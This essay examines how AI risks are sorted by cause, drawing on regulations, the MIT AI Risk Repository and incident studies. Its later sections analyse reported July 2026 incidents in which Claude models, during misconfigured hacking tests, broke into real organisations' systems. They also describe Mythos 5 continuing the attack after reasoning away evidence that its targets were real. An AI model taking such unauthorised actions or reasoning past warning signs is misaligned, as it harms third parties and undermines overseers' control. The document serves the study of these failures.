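A causal taxonomy also groups some risks that other schemes separate. It puts the voice fraud and a terrorist's use of AI to design a pathogen together under misuse. Developers' frameworks separate them because only the pathogen requires a capability they treat as potentially catastrophic, and AILuminate puts the fraud under nonviolent crimes and the pathogen under indiscriminate weapons. A causal taxonomy also groups *Mata* with a chatbot that accidentally reveals a stranger's address, since both are malfunctions. Weidinger and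 colleagues would put *Mata* under misinformation and the revealed address under information hazards, and these categories lead to different tests.

### Does binding law avoid causal categories?

One might expect binding law to sort by use or capability and discussion papers to sort by cause. The documents covered so far support the first half of this better than the second:

| Document | Binding? | What it mainly sorts by |
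|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, main provisions | Yes | Use and capability, with some bans on content |
| EU AI Act, Recital 110 | No | Causes and harms together |
| China's Basic Security Requirements, 2024 | Companies must follow them, according to Zeng and colleagues | Content |
| TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 | No | Cause |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | No | Cause |
| UK government's paper for the 2023 summit | No | Partly cause |
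| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, 2023 | No | Affected party |
| NIST's profile on generative AI, 2024 | No | Alphabetical order, with causes in a footnote |

None of the binding rules uses misuse, malfunction and structural risk as its main headings, but they sort by more than use or capability. China's requirements, for example, list 31 risks in training data and generated content, including the promotion of ethnic hatred and gender discrimination. The non-binding documents vary more, and neither of NIST's puts cause first.

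The best evidence comes from comparing documents by the same body. TC260 published both Chinese documents in the same year, but it sorted risks by cause in its general framework and by content in the document setting out what companies should prevent. Similarly, within a single EU law, the recital covers misuse and loss of control, while the binding provisions depend on uses, capabilities and prohibited content.

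Zeng and colleagues found mandatory requirements in the AI Act for seven of their 45 groups of risks. The count rose to 23 when they also included recitals and the EU's data protection law. Because the second count includes another law, the gap doesn't measure the effect of recitals alone, but it suggests that European lawmakers discussed many more risks than they turned into specific duties under the Act.

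This is probably because a company can estimate a model's training computation, state its intended uses and test its output before releasing it, but cannot know which customers will turn out to be criminals. A rule that applied only to misuse would therefore be hard to follow in advance.

The pattern holds only for rules about AI systems. Laws about people's conduct often depend on intent. The criminal who copied the director's voice committed fraud because he deceived the clerk on purpose, and Castel penalized Mata's lawyers only after finding that they had acted in bad faith.

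## What happens when causal categories are applied to published risks and real incidents?

People who publish lists of AI risks attribute them to AI systems about as often as to humans. But when Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) sorted 499 real incidents involving generative AI for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, the most common failure by far was someone deliberately using the system to hurt others. Both findings can be true because the lists cover what their writers expect to go wrong, while the incidents are events that somebody noticed and reported.

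### How the MIT repository was built

The figures on published risks come from the AI Risk Repository, the MIT database. Slattery and colleagues compiled it from risk classifications that other people had already published. A search of academic and preprint databases in April 2024, along with citations and tips from experts, produced 17,288 records. The team screened 7,945 and left out the rest once software trained on their choices suggested that few relevant ones remained. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts later recommended another 44, of which 22 qualified, bringing the total to 65 by March 2025.

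The repository excludes documents about a single industry, place, tool or type of risk, and anything not in English. After registering their plan, the researchers also decided to exclude documents that discussed only the sources of risk in the abstract, so the repository leaves out some of the literature on causes even though it sorts risks by cause. Of the 65 documents they included, only eight defined risk, and 25 did not describe their method in any detail.

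The team copied each category and subcategory of risk in its original wording. To sort the entries, they picked the published classification that fitted best, tried it on a sample, changed it where entries did not fit, and tried again. The classification of causes started from Yampolskiy's eight pathways and needed three rounds of changes. The classification of hazards and harms started from the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues.

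The two taxonomies are separate because some writers, such as Critch and Russell, explain how a risk arises without listing specific harms, while others list harms without explaining how they arise. With both taxonomies, a user can select discrimination risks and then separate deliberate discrimination from accidental discrimination.

### Who, whether on purpose, and when

The causal taxonomy classifies each risk in three ways. The table shows the categories for each and how often coders chose them in the first version of the repository (777 risks from 43 documents), the 2025 version (1,612 from 65) and the version Slattery and colleagues published in a journal in March 2026 (1,725 from 74).

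| Question | Answer | Meaning | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A person's decision or action causes the risk | 34% | 39% | 38% |
| | AI | An AI system's decision or action causes it | 51% | 41% | 42% |
| | Other | Something else causes it, or the cause is unclear | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| Intent | Intentional | The outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal | 35% | 34% | 35% |
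| | Unintentional | The outcome is an unexpected result of pursuing a goal | 37% | 35% | 35% |
| | Other | The source does not make the intent clear | 27% | 31% | About 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment | The risk occurs before end users have the product | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| | After deployment | The risk occurs once the product is in use | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| | Other | The source gives no clear time, or the risk spans both | 24% | 25% | 25% |

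These percentages cover only the risks that the team could code by cause, which in 2025 were 1,390 of the 1,612. Of the rest, 135 came with too little information and 87 did not meet the team's definition of a risk.

"Intentional" is broader here than in most discussions of misuse, because it only requires that the outcome was expected. A company that keeps selling a product it knows is harmful seems to count, although Critch and Russell would say that it did not intend to harm anyone. AI systems can also act intentionally under this definition, and in 2025, 5% of the coded risks involved an AI system acting intentionally after deployment.

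The combination closest to misuse (caused by a human, on purpose, after deployment) accounted for 18% of the coded risks in 2025. The one closest to malfunction (caused by an AI system, by accident, after deployment) accounted for 15%. So only a third of published risks fit clearly into the two best-known causal categories. The rest are spread across many combinations, none above 9%.

Structural risk has no combination of its own. A risk that comes from interactions among many companies' systems would probably go under "Other" for entity, as would a risk with a vague source. Until 2025, coders also used "Other" when a risk fitted more than one answer. The 2026 definition explicitly adds risks that arise from interaction between people and AI. We therefore can't tell how many of the risks in the 21% are structural, come from human-AI interaction or are badly described.

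### What the percentages measure

Coders followed each source's wording, so the results depend on phrasing. They would put "chatbots invent court decisions" under AI and "lawyers file chatbot output without checking it" under human, though both describe what happened in *Mata*.

The results also depend on which documents are included. The share of risks attributed to AI fell from 51% to 41% between the first two versions. If the MIT team coded the same proportion of risks in both versions and did not change the old codes, only about a third of the newly added risks were attributed to AI. One of the additions was the classification by Zeng and colleagues, many of whose 314 categories are misuses of AI by people. If the team entered each category separately, this one document could have noticeably lowered the share attributed to AI.

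The number of entries depends on how finely each writer divides a risk, so privacy could count as one entry or twenty. The entries also don't record likelihood or severity, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, so an awkward chatbot reply counts as much as a pandemic. Yet in the 2026 article they suggest that regulators could address the risks attributed to humans through training requirements and the 42% attributed to AI through technical standards.

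That advice relies too much on the label. A document can attribute a risk to an AI system even when the easiest way to prevent that risk is to train the system's users, as *Mata* shows. The same article tells companies that many "AI risks" need human intervention during design, development or governance. The repository is more useful as a checklist, since a company can go through the entries and notice a risk it had forgotten, whatever the label.

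### Seven domains of harm

The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The shares in this table are from the first version, which had 23 because the team had not yet added multi-agent risks.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 16% |
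| Privacy and security | Leaked or inferred private information; security weaknesses and attacks | 14% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem | 7% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 14% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | 8% |
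| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 18% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 24% |

Few documents cover most of the 24 subdomains. In 2026 the average document covered eight, and the broadest covered 20. Only 7% of the documents mentioned multi-agent risks, and 3% mentioned the welfare of AI systems.

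Like the scheme it grew from, this taxonomy mixes causes with harms. Besides misuse, it lists "competitive dynamics", which is a reason companies release unsafe systems, not a kind of harm. The domains also overlap. A campaign of AI-generated disinformation belongs under both misinformation and misuse, but coders had to choose whichever seemed more relevant. The low figure for misinformation may partly reflect such choices.

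### What went wrong in 499 incidents

Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University started from real incidents instead of lists of risks. They took the incidents from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. People submit incidents to both collections, and others review them. The researchers kept only the incidents in which a generative system was at fault.

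For each incident, two of the researchers recorded the type of output, up to two kinds of harm, up to two groups of people harmed, and every failure that applied. They trained together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and discussed their disagreements until they settled them. They grouped the failures by the stage at which each arose:

| Stage | Total | Failures recorded |
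|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86), poor training data (25), demand for resources (3) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56), failure to meet users' expectations (36), weakness against adversarial prompts (19), failed safety features (13), lack of common sense (2) |
| Release | 9 | Uses the developer did not anticipate (6), unclear limitations (3) |
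| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7) |

The failures in a row can add up to more than the row's total, presumably because an incident with two failures at the same stage counts only once towards the total. If so, about 60% of the incidents involved a failure in how someone used the system, and 40% involved malicious use. Hallucination appeared in 11%.

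A failure in use is not always misuse in the causal sense. In undisclosed or unwelcome use, someone uses AI where others expected human work, as when a student cheats on an essay. Improper use includes professionals who don't check the output. In contested use, it is unclear whether anyone used AI, as when a teacher wrongly accuses a student of using it. Adding all 301 to a "misuse" column would overstate the number of people who meant harm by about half.

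Most of the malicious incidents involved deepfakes. Criminals copied executives' voices to defraud companies. Others made pornographic images of people without their knowledge, or faked events to mislead voters. Malicious use was the most common failure for systems that produce images, audio, video or several types of output, while hallucination was common among systems that produce text. The overall figures therefore depend on how many incidents involve each type of system. Text systems accounted for 219 of the 499 incidents, and a database with more of them would probably contain a larger share of hallucinations.

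The researchers allowed several failures per incident but recorded only 557, an average of 1.1 per incident. One reason may be their instruction to look for the technical or user issue that "most proximally contributed" to the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had objected to this focus on the last step in a causal chain. If a company skipped safety tests to beat a rival, the data might show only that a safety feature failed.

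Court filings with invented cases were an exception. Li and colleagues recorded both hallucination and improper use for these incidents, one of which involved Google's chatbot Bard and Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer. They reasoned that the harm required both the chatbot's false output and a person who failed to verify it.

### Who was harmed

Most of the incidents harmed outsiders, meaning people who had not chosen to interact with the AI system. Individuals other than the user were the largest group, followed by society as a whole. The most common category of harm was loss of autonomy, which includes impersonation and the loss of rights to one's work or likeness. It appeared 178 times, and the victim was an outsider in all but one case.

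Outsiders were also harmed by different failures, mostly malicious or undisclosed use, while hallucination was the failure most often linked to harm to users, their organizations and developers. A developer who only tests whether a model's output is accurate therefore mainly protects its own customers. Li and colleagues add that this pattern weakens accountability, because the people who benefit from a system bear little of the risk and its victims often have to go to court.

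When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers assumed the worst. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and they coded it as though the decision had been wrong and she had suffered greatly. Their data therefore include assumed harm as well as actual harm.

Harm to users may also be undercounted. Both collections define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC requires it to be sudden. Someone who slowly loses the habit of thinking critically, or grows dependent on a chatbot over two years, has no event to report. Structural harm is just as hard to record. Li and colleagues counted two cases of environmental harm and one of job loss, which is weak evidence of how often AI puts people out of work.

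### What gets reported

Li and colleagues warn that the incidents they studied probably do not reflect the real scope or frequency of harm. They suspect the databases contain too many deepfakes, which make good news stories, and too few failures inside companies, which don't have to disclose them. Employees who use AI secretly at work also have good reason not to report failures. Li and colleagues hope confidential reporting will help, and mention a repository that MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, is developing.

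Reporting bias could change the ranking of causes considerably, though nobody knows how large the bias is. If malicious incidents were three times as likely as others to reach the databases, a reported share of 40% would correspond to a true share of only 18%.

The number of incidents found also depends on who is looking. Li and colleagues recorded 13 cases that undermined due process. Charlotin, who searches specifically for court decisions about hallucinated material, had 1,455 by May 2026. Much of the difference is due to the later date, but general databases would probably miss most of his cases because small fines for false citations are no longer newsworthy.

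Even the number of incidents depends on what one counts. In 2025 Slattery and colleagues wrote that the AI Incident Database had over 3,000 instances of harm or near harm. But according to Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, it contained 869 incidents in January 2025, based on 4,406 media reports. The 3,000 figure was probably a count of reports, and a famous case can have dozens of those.

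Better reporting would still not show what caused the harm. Li and colleagues say they usually cannot infer from public information whether a failure caused a harm, and they call their analysis strictly correlative. The count of 198 includes a fraud that used a cloned voice, for example, even though the fraudster might have succeeded with an ordinary phone call or a forged email.

### Why other studies found different causes

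Velázquez and colleagues (2024) studied 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI. According to Li and colleagues, that study found that most of the harm was not malicious and that the great majority of incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the system. In Li and colleagues' own study, most incidents harmed people who had not interacted with the system. Malicious use was the most common single failure there, but it accounted for only about 40% of incidents, so the two studies differ more about who was harmed than about malice. Both found that harm to autonomy was the most common kind.

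Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to generative AI. This is plausible, because a fraud classifier can wrongly block a customer's payment but can't imitate the customer's voice. They cite a study of speech generators by Hutiri and colleagues (2024), in which most of the harm fell on people other than the user. But speech generators are especially suited to impersonation, so the study supports the explanation for cloned voices more than for chatbots.

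The studies also differed in method. Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents, whereas Li and colleagues did it by hand. The two teams may also have defined "interacting" differently. A coder who counts a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car as interacting with it will find more harm to people who interact with AI. Separating these explanations would require the same coders to apply the same definitions to generative and other systems, which neither team did.

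A classification scheme can limit what researchers find. Raji and colleagues (2022) developed an earlier taxonomy from 283 incidents that focused on engineering failures in AI. Li and colleagues started from this taxonomy but had to add new categories, because many of their incidents came from how people had used the system. Their largest category, malicious use, was not a type of engineering failure. If they had kept the older taxonomy unchanged, they would have had to leave such incidents out or blame the technology.

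### Developers, researchers and the news

Rao and colleagues compared published risks with incidents more directly, using the MIT domains for both. They added a third source, the model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A model card describes a model and its limitations. Of 461,181 cards, 64,116 had a section on risks, but about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantial, usually because the developer had left the template blank. The others mentioned 37,401 risks, many of them copied from other cards.

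| Domain | Model cards | MIT repository (967 risks) | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus AI system failures | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

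Developers wrote mostly about problems they could see when testing a model, such as biased or faulty output. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation, which depend on how people behave and are hard to foresee.

The evidence for this is strong for developers, who mentioned misuse in only 4% of cases, but weaker for researchers. Rao and colleagues explain that socioeconomic harm makes up a small share of the incident database because it is slow and rarely makes the news. Underreporting of slow harm would also raise the share of everything else, including misuse, so it could explain part of the gap between 17% and 22%.

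### How far do coders agree?

Slattery and colleagues had one reviewer code each risk and discuss difficult ones with the team. They report that, before screening began, two people agreed on whether to include 21 of 23 papers, but this did not measure agreement on what causes a risk. In the 2026 article, they say that coding everything twice would have reduced the chance of error, and that they have not tested whether other people can apply the taxonomies reliably.

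The missing test matters most where the results are close. In 2025 the gap between risks attributed to AI and to humans was two percentage points, or about 28 of the 1,390 coded risks. Recoding 14 risks from AI to human would have closed it. Results for a combination such as "human, on purpose, after deployment" are even less certain, because the coder has to make three judgements. If two coders agreed on each facet 90% of the time, and their disagreements were independent across facets, they would agree on all three only 73% of the time.

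Li and colleagues had two coders, which is an improvement, but they report only that the coders reached consensus, not how often they had disagreed first. Consensus can also hide a doubtful category, because two people who talk for long enough will usually agree on something. Still, the main result does not depend on a few borderline cases. They recorded malicious use three and a half times as often as hallucination, a difference that only very careless coding could produce by mistake.

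The best available figure on agreement comes from Rao and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o to sort the MIT risks into the seven domains. It chose the same domain as the MIT coders 83% of the time. If GPT-4o used each domain about as often as the coders did in the first version, the two would agree about 17% of the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa would be roughly 0.8. That is good agreement, but it is between a language model and single human coders, and it was measured only for domains, not for entity, intent or timing.

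Many of the mismatches came from overlapping categories. One entry described a flawless system that someone uses in a way its developers never planned. The MIT coders put this under AI system failures and GPT-4o put it under misuse, and both choices are defensible. Of the risks that the MIT coders had placed in other categories, GPT-4o put 32 under misuse, which is about three percentage points if the test covered all 967 risks. This further weakens the comparison between researchers and the news, because humans coded the MIT risks while GPT-4o coded the incidents. The change of coder might account for up to three of the five points between 17% and 22%.

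The sources are also becoming less independent of each other. Li and colleagues used the MIT causal taxonomy to help think of possible failures. *Repository Update* (2025) then added their taxonomy to the MIT AI Risk Repository as one of nine new frameworks, and the AI Incident Database now includes the MIT causal taxonomy among its taxonomies. Shared categories make results easier to compare, but if future studies of incidents and of published risks agree, it may be partly because they borrowed from each other.

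Coders could agree on a cause and still be wrong. Suppose two people had read complaints in August 2025 that Claude was inserting Thai words into English answers. The scheme of Li and colleagues lists gibberish as an example of a failure to meet users' expectations, which it places under development and evaluation. Both coders would probably have chosen that category. The actual cause was a wrong setting on some of Anthropic's servers, which the company's engineers could inspect but the coders could not have identified from public complaints.

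Engineers normally analyse how a system could fail by starting from its components and functions and working out how each could go wrong. Li and colleagues say they had to work backwards from published accounts, without access to any components. They recommend using their counts to decide which kinds of failure engineers should examine first with the normal method.

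## Can a failure with several causes be given one category?

An investigator can know everything that contributed to a failure and still have to choose one contribution as the cause. Full access to a company's servers is therefore not always enough to categorize a failure, though it would have let an engineer find the wrong setting that made Claude produce Thai words.

In *Mata*, ChatGPT invented court decisions and the lawyers filed them without checking. A common test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. Both the inventions and the careless filing pass this test, because the court would have received no fake decisions if either had been absent. The firm's limited database subscription might pass too. Philosophers call the choice among such conditions the problem of causal selection.

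### Why people pick one condition out of many

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie discusses a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit could not have burned the house down by itself, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. A fire could also have started without a short circuit, for example from an overturned lamp. Mackie argues that the short circuit was part of a set of conditions that were together enough to start the fire, and that the others would not have been enough without it. He calls such a cause an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

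The missing sprinkler fits this definition as well as the short circuit does. Mackie says people name one and not the other because they ask about causes against a background, which he calls a causal field. Suppose a man who has worked with radiation develops skin cancer. Someone who asks why he has it now, when he used to be healthy, may blame the radiation. But the radiation doesn't explain why he has cancer and his equally exposed colleagues don't, so anyone asking that must look for something else, such as a difference in his genes.

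Germund Hesslow argues in *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988) that people select as the cause the condition that distinguishes a case from whatever they compare it with. Someone who compares Schwartz with a lawyer who used a chatbot and looked up every citation will name the missing check as the cause. Someone who compares him with an equally careless lawyer who used a reliable database will name the chatbot. Each answer is correct for its own comparison, so two people who disagree about the cause may be answering different questions.

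Norms also affect which cause people choose. In *Cause and Norm* (2009), Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe discuss an experiment about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are not. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs one. Both contributed equally to the shortage, but participants mostly said the professor caused it.

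Hitchcock and Knobe explain that people imagine how events could have gone differently, and more readily imagine an abnormal event going normally than the reverse. "Abnormal" covers whatever is unusual, breaks a rule or departs from how a device should work. People can therefore single out a cause without blaming anyone. In another of their examples, a machine short-circuits when two wires touch a battery at once, and only one of the wires is supposed to touch it. People pick out the other wire as the cause.

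A single causal label includes a judgement about who or what should have been different. Calling a failure a malfunction implies that the system should have behaved differently, while calling it misuse implies that the user should have. Hitchcock and Knobe think it is useful to single out the abnormal condition as the cause, because it is often the best one to change. This works less well when several people broke a norm, or when people haven't agreed on what the norm is.

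### Three breaches during misconfigured tests

Both problems arose in July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. In these tests, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to find secret information on another machine. According to the prompt, everything was simulated and Claude had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose test environment it was using, had misunderstood each other, and a misconfiguration left the internet connection open.

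Three models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it did | How it responded to the signs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems | Argued itself back into the view that it was in a simulation |
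| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The open connection passes the test for a cause, since Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Other conditions probably pass too. The prompt did not say which systems were off limits, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards it ships with its public models, as is standard for such tests, and it says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

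The models' own behaviour also affected the outcome. In a later assessment, published on 9 September, Anthropic describes restarting the models partway through the original runs and editing what they saw. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that it was unauthorised. The internal model's decision to stop was partly luck, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

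### How Anthropic changed its answer

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model in a test). It reasoned that the models had attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that these were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic still called the configuration error the "proximate cause", but added that the error had exposed a second failure, the models' misaligned behaviour. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task, which it calls recklessness.

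In July, Anthropic relied largely on what the models had written in their reasoning. By September it had new evidence about the same events. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

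The company's comparison had also changed. If the same model had been in a properly sealed environment, nobody outside would have been harmed, so in that comparison the configuration explains the harm. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the test to compare models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. The models faced the same type of scenario, so here the model explains the difference in rates. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right when they wrote that the environment was fake.

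According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose. In Mackie's terms, the mistaken configuration was a necessary part of one set of conditions, but another set can produce a similar failure without it.

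The model's behaviour itself had human causes. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. It left these exercises out of the other version, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released it, but the company now considers leaving them out a mistake. In an experiment, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with more of these exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

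This experiment measures a causal effect more directly than a coder reading an incident report can, though only for behaviour in simulations. It also makes the cause harder to classify as human or AI, because a person's decision contributed to what the AI did. Anthropic still could not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning, or fully explain why it was so severe in Mythos 5.

### Who should have acted otherwise?

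Other accounts name different causes. Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, wrote that the models "broke out" of their test environment, which presents the event as something the models did. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* rejects this description and attributes the event to the misconfiguration. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), combines the two by calling the event a malfunction due to misconfiguration. The OECD does not treat such entries as its official view.

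In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) focused on the people who should have noticed the failure. He pointed out that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual network traffic, and who was responsible for reviewing the logs. He was also troubled that Mythos 5 had reached a correct conclusion and then reasoned against it.

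In the pen experiment, only the professor broke a rule, but here several reasonable norms were broken at once: a company should seal its test environments and monitor them, and an agent should stop when the evidence shows that its target is real. Anyone who names a single cause is choosing which of these norms to emphasize.

A company also has an interest in which category is chosen. Customers may worry less about a wrong setting in a test than about reckless behaviour in a model they can buy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists Nathan Calvin's criticisms of the company. One is about a letter to Congress that called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", a claim Anthropic later walked back. The company says its early analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It also published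 the evidence against its first judgement, which a company concerned only with its reputation would have had little reason to do.

In July, Anthropic said it was planning repairs as if it alone were responsible, although many factors had contributed. Engineers call this a blameless postmortem. It lets them fix several things without first agreeing on a cause, but it doesn't help someone who has to enter one category in a database.

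### Did anyone intend the harm?

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular intended to harm the three organisations, but Anthropic deliberately instructed the models to break into a target. What the people did was therefore "unintentional" only if the outcome being classified is the breach of a real system.

The same difficulty applies to the models. Slattery and colleagues classify a risk as intentional if the outcome was expected. Opus 4.7 expected the breach, since it recognised that the company was real and set out to break into its systems. But it assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company from the test network and the names matched. A coder could therefore label the breach "intentional", because the model expected to breach a real company, or "unintentional", because it apparently did not expect to do so without permission.

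With Mythos 5, even what the model believed is uncertain. Early in the run it wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then it concluded that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the environment. Anthropic's study of the model's internal activity weakly suggests that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Anthropic now says it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

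### Does a test count as before deployment?

Anthropic runs these tests before it releases a model, so by the most literal reading, the harm occurred before deployment. The MIT definitions lead to the same answer.

This answer is easy to give but could mislead a reader. Someone who filters a database for pre-deployment risks might expect flawed data and bad design decisions, which a developer can still correct before they affect anyone outside the company. Here the models broke into other organisations' systems, in runs that each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. It made no difference to those organisations that the models were not yet on sale. Casar used the term "internally deployed" when he asked how often a model had acted outside its authorised container. A scheme could handle such cases by classifying systems according to whether they can affect anyone outside the company, rather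 than whether the company has released them.

### What three schemes make of the case

Three causal schemes give different answers, and some of the answers depend on which of Anthropic's accounts the coder reads. The entries in this table are judgement calls:

| Scheme | From the July account | From the September account |
|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Human, unintentional, before deployment | AI or "other", intent unclear, before deployment |
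| Shah and colleagues | Mistake | Misalignment, set off by a mistake in configuration |
| Li and colleagues | Possibly excluded | Failed safety features, or failure to meet users' expectations |

Slattery and colleagues code each risk as its source presents it, so a coder would be right to change the label in September even though the event was the same. Coding the entity as "other" would group this case with risks that have no clear cause, but this case is hard to classify because it has several.

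These incidents are well below Shah and colleagues' threshold for severe harm, but their definitions can still be applied to them. The new evidence about what the models knew moves the case from mistakes to misalignment. Because they define "know" broadly, biased reasoning would be misalignment even if Mythos 5 was sincere. Shah and colleagues also define a mistake as a "short sequence of outputs" that directly causes harm, and a run of ten hours or more hardly fits that definition. The case is not structural, because a change to one system's safety controls would have prevented it.

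Li and colleagues included an incident only if a generative system was "at fault". A researcher who accepted the July account could decide that the fault was in the network and leave the case out, so the judgement about cause would affect the number of incidents counted as well as the label. The paper's list of 14 failures has no entry for a badly configured test, and its instruction to look for the most proximal issue does not settle the category. Anthropic identifies the configuration as that issue, but the model's attack was closer in time to the harm.

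### Leveson's objection to root causes

Safety engineers have a more basic objection to looking for a single cause. Nancy Leveson, whose reactor example showed an accident without a failed component, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that an investigator who works backwards through a chain of events must stop somewhere, and that the stopping point is often arbitrary. Investigators stop when they reach a familiar type of event or one they know how to correct, or when they run out of information. In the Anthropic case, an investigator could stop at the attack, the open connection, the misunderstanding between the companies or the decision about training.

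Leveson proposes a different model of accidents, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. Managers, engineers and software act as controllers. Each gives instructions to a process, receives feedback, and relies on a picture of the process's current state. An accident can happen when a controller's picture is wrong and no feedback corrects it, even if every component works as specified.

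This describes the Anthropic case well. Anthropic and Irregular both thought the environment was sealed, and Anthropic told Claude so in the prompt. Feedback could have corrected all of them, but nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests or monitored the logs during them. The models did receive feedback when they saw evidence that the internet was real, but two of them failed to act on it properly.

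System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for using this model before an accident. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent, then draw the control structure, showing who can instruct whom and what feedback each receives. Next they go through the instructions and ask how each could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give a necessary instruction, give one that is dangerous in the circumstances, give one at the wrong time, or end one too soon or too late. Finally, they work out what could lead a controller to do any of these things.

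In these tests, starting a run is dangerous while the network is open, so someone should first check that the network is closed. The run must be stopped once a model reaches the real internet, so someone or something must be able to notice and stop it. Anthropic has since installed monitors that halt a run if a model probes the boundary of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Analysts using STPA could have recommended these monitors without having to predict whether the model would be mistaken, biased or malicious.

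Li and colleagues, citing Rismani and colleagues (2023), say that STPA is better at finding problems that emerge from a whole system than at examining individual components. But analysts need to know how the organisation really works, including who can halt a test at a partner company outside working hours, and two teams may draw the control structure differently. STPA also produces safety requirements for one system, which a regulator cannot easily combine across many incidents.

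### Categories as triage

A defender of causal categories can reply that they were never meant to explain an accident. A hospital nurse who sends a patient to the heart clinic is choosing who should see the patient first, not making a diagnosis. Shah and colleagues use their four areas in roughly this way, to choose mitigations rather than explain a harm.

The timing of Anthropic's response supports this reply. The company began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and identified the three incidents a day later. It did not need to know what Mythos 5 believed to see that a model had reached the internet and should not have. The fuller account of the models' reasoning took until September, so a label that depended on it would have come too late to help with the first response.

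But triage works only if someone later revises the label and the first label does not keep other specialists away. If Anthropic had sent the case only to the engineers who maintain test environments, they could have closed the connection and considered the matter finished. Instead, the company said in July that it would train its models to behave better in such situations, and it went on to study their reasoning. An incident database has no similar second stage unless its editors return to old entries, and a reader who sees "operational failure" in a table cannot tell that someone chose that label within a week.

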